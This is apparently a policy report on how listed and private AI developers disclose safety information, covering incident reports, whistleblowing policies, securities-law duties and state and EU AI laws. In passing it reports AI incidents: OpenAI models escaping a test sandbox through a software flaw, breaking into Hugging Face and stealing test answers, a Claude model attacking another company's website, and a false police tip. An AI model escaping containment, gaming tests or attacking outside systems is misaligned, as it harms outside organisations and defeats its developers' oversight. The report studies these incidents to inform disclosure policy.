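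Google and Microsoft have published research on how government-linked hackers use AI models, and OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has stopped. These reports help other companies defend themselves. They are also easier to publish than accounts of the developer's own model misbehaving, because they show the developer catching someone else's wrongdoing.

OpenAI has begun to describe how it handles its own incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, includes early guidelines for investigating them, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* has a section on response and disclosure.

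Counting incident reports would be a poor way to rank the six companies. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or chosen not to disclose them. Anthropic did not yet know about the false tip on 27 September, so even a complete list of the incidents it knew about that day would have omitted it. A company that gives its models little access to the internet may also have fewer incidents to report than one that tests them on live websites.

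When a company describes how it searched for incidents, readers can better judge what it means if it reports none. Anthropic's figure of 481 million transcripts gives some idea of how extensive its search was, but not of how many incidents its methods would miss. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also looked for cases in which a model had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and found none in the tests run inside its sandbox tools. The company did find faulty settings that models had used, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Reports of near misses like these are useful to other developers, and a company that reports only actual harm would leave them out.

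### Microsoft's transparency report

Microsoft publishes an annual account of how it governs AI across the company, and released the 2026 edition on 1 September. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. Over 30% of the sensitive cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

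Microsoft wrote incident response playbooks on 13 topics in 2025. Its red team carried out more than 100 operations that year, and its security response centre handled over 11,000 submissions. The submissions count does not separate AI problems from ordinary software flaws.

These numbers show that Microsoft has a large review system, but they measure activity more than results. The summary of key findings gives the number of reviews but not how many led Microsoft to change, delay or reject a product. It also omits the severity of the reported incidents.

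Microsoft, a listed company, organises its annual report on AI governance by stages of its governance process, such as identifying and measuring risks, rather than by model. The report therefore cannot replace a system card with dangerous-capability results for a particular model. Microsoft discloses a lot about its procedures, but readers still need evidence about individual models and incidents to judge how well those procedures work.

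### Whistleblowing policies

Employees may know about incidents that their company has missed or chosen not to disclose. A whistleblowing policy explains how they can report a concern and how the company will protect them from retaliation. Anthropic and OpenAI, both private at the time, were the only companies in the institute's 2026 index to publish a full whistleblowing policy.

The institute also scored the policies from 0 to 10 against 29 criteria, using public documents and companies' answers to its survey.

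| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy public | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

(The overall score also includes a category for checking how well the system works, in which Meta got 2 and the others got 0.)

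Google scored almost as well as Anthropic, but much of the evidence came from its survey answers rather than public documents. Its public code of conduct explains how employees can raise concerns and promises no retaliation. Meta refers to a whistleblower policy in its code of conduct but does not publish the policy. The company told the institute that it was developing further procedures for AI risks.

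xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so its score relies on what it told the institute for the previous edition. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, and xAI may therefore protect employees better than its score suggests.

The institute did not score Microsoft but cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its internal reporting system. Such companies publish annual figures on whistleblowing. None of the five scored companies earned points for measuring how well its system works, for example by tracking the outcomes of reports or the number of retaliation cases.

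The reviewers criticised Meta most harshly, writing that its record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and by other cases of suppressing dissent. A non-disparagement agreement is a contractual promise not to criticise a company, often made in return for severance pay. In the best-known case, Meta obtained an arbitration order in March 2025 that stopped a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticising the company.

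Most of that book was not about AI safety, but an engineer who had signed a similar agreement might take the case as a warning. Meta also scored zero on whether its policy explicitly exempts safety concerns from such agreements, while Anthropic and Google each scored 9 and OpenAI scored 7. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

Like Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had records that fell short of their policies. The reviewers cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI. Two of the three companies are listed, and all three scored much higher than xAI for their written policies.

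Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about AI safety, just before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he claims retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages.

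Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. These are one side's allegations in a court case, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks he says he warned about.

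xAI was still private at the time of the alleged firing, which came about a month after it published its Risk Management Framework. In the framework, xAI wrote that its employees had whistleblower protections for raising concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Kim says he complained internally, which xAI's statement does not clearly cover.

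## What securities law makes a listed developer disclose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces disclosure duties that apply to a company because its shares trade on an exchange. None of the main duties depends on whether an AI model is dangerous. They usually cover a safety problem only if it could affect the company's value or contradicts a claim the company has already made.

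### The duties in order

| Duty | When it applies | Does it bind a private company? |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Before the first public sale of shares | Only when it prepares to list |
| 10-K and 10-Q | Every year and every quarter | Usually not |
| 8-K | Within four business days of certain major events | Usually not |
| Regulation FD | When a company shares material information with selected investors | Usually not |
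| Rule 10b-5 | When anyone misleads people who buy or sell securities | Yes |

A company's disclosure duties start with the S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy the shares can sue over a material error or omission in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares have a defence if they can show that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost none.

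After listing, a company files an annual report, the 10-K, and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year. Its chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify both. The 10-Q must include any material changes to the risks described in the last 10-K.

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), proposed in May, would let companies file one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly reports. A company would choose each year by ticking a box on its 10-K, or on its S-1 if it was going public, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). Many might keep reporting quarterly. The law firm Jones Day, in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), notes that fewer than 10% of British companies stopped doing so when the UK dropped its requirement in 2014.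 A developer that did switch could release several new models in the six months between reports.

The SEC has also drafted a rule that would reduce disclosure for all companies and has sent it to the White House for review, according to the CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves*. The association's examples concern executive pay.

A company must report some events on Form 8-K within four business days, without waiting for its next periodic report. These events include bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a director. Since December 2023 they have also included material cybersecurity incidents, for which the four days run from when the company decides that the incident is material. No 8-K item covers a dangerous test result.

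Form 8-K's cybersecurity item would also not cover many AI incidents, because it concerns harm to the company's own systems and data. If OpenAI had been listed when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the damage to OpenAI's own research infrastructure might have required an 8-K if it was material. The damage to Hugging Face alone probably would not have, and neither would Claude's attack on another company's website.

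Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, bars a listed company from giving material information to favoured analysts or shareholders before everyone else. It does not require the company to publish anything. A developer can still show unreleased test results to an external evaluator that has agreed to keep them confidential.

Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements about material facts, and half-truths that mislead by omission. The person suing must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The rule covers private companies too, and the SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed. It also applies to statements outside SEC filings, so a false claim in a system card could lead to a lawsuit if investors relied on it.

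### What counts as material

Most of these duties depend on whether information is material. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had told its shareholders before they voted on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available.

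The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. It feared that managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the definition of materiality to Rule 10b-5. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed a higher price. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Because a merger matters so much to a small company, merger talks can be material even when they might well fail.

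In *Basic*, the Court wrote that silence, "absent a duty to disclose", is not misleading, and it confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission. *Basic* also made it much easier for shareholders to sue as a group. They don't each have to prove that they read the misleading statement, because the Court presumes that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information. That presumption rarely helps investors in a private company, so the same careless sentence in a system card carries more legal risk once the developer lists.

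### A dangerous result at a very profitable company

Suppose a developer finds that its new model substantially helps someone trying to make a pathogen. The company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use the model to start an outbreak in the next year, which would kill 50,000 people and cost the company $20 billion in damages, fines and lost business. These numbers are invented.

The expected toll of an outbreak is 50 deaths, and the company's expected loss is $20 million. If the company belongs to a group that earns $100 billion a year, roughly what Alphabet made in 2024, that loss is 0.02% of annual profit. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an item below 5% of profit is immaterial, though SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies can't rely on it alone. The expected loss would reach 5% of profit only if the chance of an outbreak were 25%.

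For a company that earned $500 million a year, the same expected loss would be 4% of profit, and an outbreak would probably bankrupt it. *Too Big to Disclose* (2017), by the legal scholar George Georgiev, explains that because companies judge materiality relative to their own size, the largest ones can leave out matters that would be significant in absolute terms. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and Microsoft's AI teams are all part of companies this large.

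The calculation is too simple in one respect, because courts ask what a reasonable investor would care about rather than apply a formula. Share prices can move by far more than the expected loss. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement, which investors took as a sign that Google was falling behind in AI. A test result that blocked the release of a flagship model could have a similar effect, which would make it material regardless of the chance of an outbreak.

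Even then, the company might be able to wait until its next periodic report to publish the result, provided that it was not selling shares in the meantime and had not already said something that the result made misleading. A developer that had announced "our tests found no dangerous capabilities" would have a much weaker case for waiting than one that had announced nothing.

### AI safety in the annual reports

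Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), which covers 2025, and Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, each have a risk factor about problems in developing and using AI. The table classifies every sentence in those two risk factors.

| Type of statement | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | 4 | 13 |
| Admission of past events, without naming any | 0 | 1 |
| Named event | 0 | 0 |
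| Test result | 0 | 0 |
| Safety spending | 1, with no figure | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 16 |

Alphabet warns that its AI products may produce harmful or inaccurate content, discriminate, defame people or infringe copyright, among other problems. It says it has devoted "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its products, but may not catch every problem before it arises. It also reports spending more than $200 billion on research and development over five years, but does not list safety spending separately.

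Microsoft is a little more forthcoming. It acknowledges that it has "experienced, and expect[s] to continue to experience" cases in which its AI had unintended consequences or operated inconsistently with its responsible AI policies. Investors can't tell from this how many cases there were or how serious they were. Microsoft also warns that AI companions could make users harmfully dependent on them.

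Microsoft is much more specific about a cyberattack in the same 10-K. It explains that a hacking group linked to a foreign government entered its systems through an old test account in November 2023, read company emails and later reached some of its source code. It had already reported the attack in an 8-K in January 2024. A 10-K can evidently include a detailed account of a safety failure, so the absence of one about AI reflects either Microsoft's judgement of what is material or the lack of anything serious to report.

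The wording changes from year to year. In an earlier version of the AI section in its *Risk Factors*, Microsoft named OpenAI as a partner that might develop the AI in its products. In the latest version, Microsoft refers only to "third parties" there, although it still mentions the partnership with OpenAI elsewhere.

The risk factors in Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) run from page 57 to page 94, more than twice the length of those in Alphabet's or Microsoft's annual report. In its 10-K for 2024, Meta gave general warnings like Alphabet's, saying that its AI investments might not pay off and that generative AI exposed it to risks such as harmful content, misinformation and bias.

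Lawsuits against two of these companies help explain the careful phrasing. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, did not disclose it, and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Facebook, now Meta, lost a similar argument in 2023 over the misuse of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

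A company can respond to such rulings by disclosing what happened or by wording its warnings to cover past events too. Microsoft takes the second approach in its admission about AI. It also cautions at the start of its risk factors that it mentions past events "by way of example only" and that readers should not treat them as a complete list.

### One model in two kinds of document

Google published its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Alphabet filed its 10-K about three months later. Both describe the same family of models, but their contents overlap very little.

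In its 10-K, Alphabet calls Gemini 3 "our most intelligent AI model yet" and says that all 15 of its products with at least half a billion users rely on Gemini. The AI risk factor does not name any model or mention biological weapons or a model acting against its developer's wishes, both of which Google had tested for. Google disclosed in the safety report that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical capability level.

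Even on governance, a subject investors traditionally care about, the voluntary documents are more informative. Alphabet's description of its business states that its approach to AI must be "both bold and responsible". Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), from the same month, reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases and that a council on artificial general intelligence includes members of Alphabet's board. These details fill in some of what Google's safety framework leaves vague about who makes decisions.

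Alphabet and Microsoft each state that nothing on their websites forms part of their 10-K, so their system cards are not subject to the stricter rules for filed documents, although Rule 10b-5 still applies. Microsoft discusses people's growing use of chatbots for emotional support in its voluntary report on responsible AI, but its 10-K has only one sentence on dependence.

Alphabet warns that a series of related security issues might prove material together even if none was material when it happened. The same reasoning could apply to a series of minor AI incidents, but the company would have to keep track of them.

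### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can also ask for information by putting a proposal on the ballot for its annual meeting. Rule 14a-8 governs when eligible shareholders can do this and when the company may leave a proposal off (Ballotpedia, 2026). A shareholder who has held $2,000 of stock for three years is eligible. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore one even if a majority votes for it. Investors in a private company have no equivalent right, though a large investor may be able to get answers by asking.

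Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, used the rule to ask all three long-listed companies to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread misinformation. Its proposal received about 21% of votes at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. A December 2024 proposal at Microsoft about where the company got its AI training data received about 36%.

These percentages understate support among ordinary shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold most of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.7% of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2025. With that share in the founders' hands, 18% of all votes would be 38% of the rest. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry about 61% of the votes based on the share counts in its *Form 10-K* (2025). The 17% there would be about 44% of the remaining votes. Microsoft has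 no controlling founder, so its 21% was probably the weakest result of the three among ordinary shareholders.

It is hard to show that the votes led to more disclosure. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the first vote, but it had committed to that report in connection with a White House agreement in July 2023. And because the proposals were about misinformation and data, they would not have led to the disclosure of bioweapons test results even if they had passed.

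Boards tell shareholders about their oversight of AI, but Meta's account is mostly about investment. In the proxy statement for its annual meeting, Meta (2026) reported that directors had overseen spending on AI talent, the development of frontier models and the growth of its data centres. It also described a new risk and strategy committee.

The SEC has been making the shareholder proposal process less dependable. Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026, as Ho (2026) reported in *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*. Companies had to decide for themselves, and shareholders who disagreed had to go to court. More shareholders were suing by March 2026, according to Davis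 (2026) in *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following The SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process*. The season produced six lawsuits, few compared with the number of proposals companies excluded, according to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform*. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, so the low number may partly reflect shareholders giving up.

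On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, its rule on shareholder proposals, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority. State law and each company's own rules would decide what shareholders could put to a vote. The SEC also proposed ending the notices in which investors who are not collecting votes make their case to other shareholders. A companion change in the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would give management more freedom to cast shareholders' proxy votes on proposals left out of the official materials, unless those shareholders opted out.

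The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has a reasonable complaint about how a few people use Rule 14a-8, the shareholder proposal rule. One person was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–26 season, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. But abolishing the rule would also affect everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy* defends proposals as a cheap way for large investors to communicate with directors without trying to replace them. An investor coalition cited by ESG Dive warned that changing the rule would upset a long-standing balance between investors and companies.

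For AI safety, the loss would be greatest at Microsoft, where outside shareholders could win a vote. At Alphabet and Meta they could only embarrass the founders, although a vote in which two-fifths of independent shareholders ask for a report is still public information.

### Does liability make developers more open or more careful?

*As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs* (2026), an academic's article for CNA, notes that listing would expose these companies' AI labs to public-market scrutiny for the first time. Analysts question executives every quarter, and shareholders' lawyers look for contradictions in a company's statements whenever its share price falls. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, a former corporate lawyer, jokes that "everything is securities fraud", because almost any scandal can lower a company's share price, and shareholders can then sue, claiming that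 the company misled them about it. A company that hides harm to other people can therefore be penalised under a law written for investors.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make companies disclose less. Richard Breeden, who chaired the SEC from 1989 to 1993, told Congress that shareholder litigation had a chilling effect on the "robustness and candor of disclosure". Congress responded in 1995 with a law protecting forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, which Alphabet and Microsoft both invoke at the start of their 10-Ks. The law gives companies a reason to write long lists of risks. It doesn't protect statements of present fact, such as the result of a safety test.

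Companies are most cautious around an offering, when the law restricts publicity that might stir up demand for the shares. In August 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Page and Brin shortly before Google listed. Google had to add the interview to its registration statement, which made the company legally responsible for the interview's contents. A company can still publish ordinary factual information for its customers during this period, and a system card would often qualify. Anthropic kept publishing incident reports and system cards while its offering was pending, so the restrictions don't require silence about safety.

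The annual reports fit Breeden's argument better than Levine's, because they are full of warnings and contain almost no evidence. But legal caution has not stopped Google or Meta from publishing long reports on dangerous capabilities in other documents, and private developers leave things out too, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The law seems to mostly affect which document a developer uses. A listed developer has little to gain from putting a worrying test result in its 10-K when it can put it in a system card, where fewer investors will read it and milder rules apply.

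Ann Lipton, a professor of business law, proposed a different remedy in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), which is to require large companies, listed or private, to disclose information for the public's own sake. She argued that employees, customers and the wider public have come to rely on securities filings for information about large companies, even though the filings are not written for them. As a result, the public learns only what interests investors, and much less about companies that stay private.

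## AI laws that apply whether or not a developer is listed

Lipton's proposal that large companies should inform the public for the public's own benefit has a partial counterpart in AI law. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require developers of powerful AI models to disclose safety information. Coverage depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model and, in the two states, on its revenue. The laws apply whether or not the developer's shares trade on an exchange.

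| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations for the main safety duties |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | The same | None |
| Published | Safety framework, report with each new model | Safety framework and other risk documents | Summary of training data |
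| Given to a regulator | Risks from internal use, incident reports | Ownership details, incident reports | Technical documentation, incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

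### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and other later changes as well as for the original training run, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53*, 2025). The revenue test includes affiliates, so Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division cannot avoid the law by being small units of large groups. The revenue of the social network X counted towards xAI's total even before SpaceX bought xAI. All six developers are well above the $500 million threshold. The test exempts a well-funded start-up with little revenue from most of the duties, but not a private company the size of OpenAI.

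The computing threshold is harder to apply, because few developers disclose how much computing they used. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At that speed, the million or so chip-hours that Microsoft reported for Phi-4 come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, under 4% of California's threshold. Meta's 7.38 million hours for its Llama 4 models come to about 2.7 × 10²⁵, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Both estimates are on the high side, since chips rarely run at full speed.

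Those models alone would therefore not bring either company under SB 53. Their newer models may well be larger, and Meta already publishes the kinds of document the law requires. Of the six, Microsoft is the most likely to fall outside the law. SB 53 covers companies that have trained a frontier model themselves or have started to, so selling OpenAI's models doesn't make Microsoft a frontier developer.

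The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Developers of models above it have extra safety duties, because these models count as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Llama 4 could be above or below the threshold, because Meta's total covers more than one model. Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have to document them.

### What the public sees

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law still allows developers to weaken a promise to pause, as several had already done.

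The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that includes this information meets this requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

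SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban resembles Rule 10b-5, the securities rule against misleading investors, but it applies even if nobody has bought or sold a share. A false claim in OpenAI's system card could break the law even though OpenAI has no public shareholders.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal from public disclosure among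 the late amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Disclosures under the EU AI Act go directly to officials, while California requires developers to post similar reports online, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU documents include technical documentation and a copyright policy, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. The main document that the Act requires every developer to publish is the training-data summary, which contains no safety results.

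### Incidents that the laws miss

California's incident rules would probably not have required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

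In the Hugging Face case, the models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then stole the answers to the test they were taking. It is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available. It is even harder to show that the break-in demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police would fit the definition even less.

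Arnold and Llerena object that a company may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated, even though one purpose of reporting is to find out. Even a compulsory report has to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. They also warn that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

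The public will not see individual incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so readers will not be able to tell from it whether listed developers report more incidents than private ones.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable in the EU, but that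 a similar incident in future may not be.

### New York, Illinois and the threat of a federal override

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The original version went further than California's SB 53, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version adopts California's thresholds and most of its approach. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) from Machine Herald, an AI-written news site. California usually allows 15 days.

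New York's law also requires ownership disclosures, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists among the law's main additions. Securities law already requires listed companies to disclose their largest shareholders, so the New York requirement should reveal the most about private developers such as OpenAI. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules.

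Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Listed companies have long had to have outside auditors check their accounts, but no securities rule requires anyone to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit and framework duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

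The federal government may override these state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

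Members of Congress from both parties have tried to write a federal AI law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A federal law could therefore be stricter than the state laws it replaced. Late that month, Congress was unlikely to act on the wider dangers of AI before November's elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

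### Who signed the EU's code

The code of practice offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatories:

| Developer | Status when the code opened for signature | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Listed | All three chapters |
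| Microsoft | Listed | All three chapters |
| Meta | Listed | None |
| OpenAI | Private | All three chapters |
| Anthropic | Private | All three chapters |
| xAI | Private | Safety and security only |

Two of the three companies in each group signed in full, so listing status doesn't predict who signed. Meta, a listed company, was the most reluctant. It had said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

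Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Signing the EU code of practice mainly affects how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code, and observers expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

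### What the companies have published under SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance frameworks, but the documents released with each model give a better idea of what SB 53 has achieved. For each company, the table lists one such document published since the law took effect and a question the document leaves open. Microsoft's entry is a framework instead, because its model card for the image generator MAI-Image-2 doesn't cover catastrophic risk.

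| Developer and status | Document | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private | Card for Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 | What test result would have crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, private | Card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | How the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra compared |
| Google, listed | Report on Gemini 4 Argon | How many deaths Google would count as severe harm |
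| Meta, listed | Report on Muse Spark | What level of remaining risk Meta would not accept |
| xAI, private | Card for Grok 4.20 | How the multi-agent mode would do on most of the tests |
| Microsoft, listed | Frontier Governance Framework | How dangerous any Microsoft model is |

SB 53 requires summaries and sets no minimum number of tests, so a report of a few pages may satisfy it. All six companies had published a framework before the law took effect, so it mainly makes some existing practices compulsory. If Google today released a frontier model three weeks before publishing its model card, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it would probably break the law.

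Developers may still be missing publication deadlines. If Grok 4.5 did go on sale without a model card in July 2026, and if its training passed the computing threshold, SpaceX missed the deadline within a month of listing. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and published its safety report in October. Whether that was late depends on whether the partners had access mainly for evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't count as a release, and on whether Google had already posted a shorter report.

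There is little sign that the law has narrowed the gap between the most and least open companies. Anthropic led xAI by 1.50 points in the winter 2025 AI Safety Index and by 2.01 in the summer 2026 edition, which included evidence from the first five months after SB 53 took effect. This is only rough evidence, because the index covers more than disclosure and xAI had stopped answering its survey. Google's and Meta's safety reports became much fuller, but Google's began improving in November 2025, when California had passed SB 53 but it did not yet apply. The EU's rules were already in force by then, and public criticism of Google's earlier model cards could explain the change as well as either law.

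### Enforcement

California does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, so it requires less of companies that promise less, and it is harder to enforce when a framework is vague.

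The EU can impose much larger penalties than California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation. A fine of 3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, which was about $350 billion, would have been about $10.5 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That is a lot of material for a small regulator, since only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of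 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about their models' attacks on outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as reporting that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

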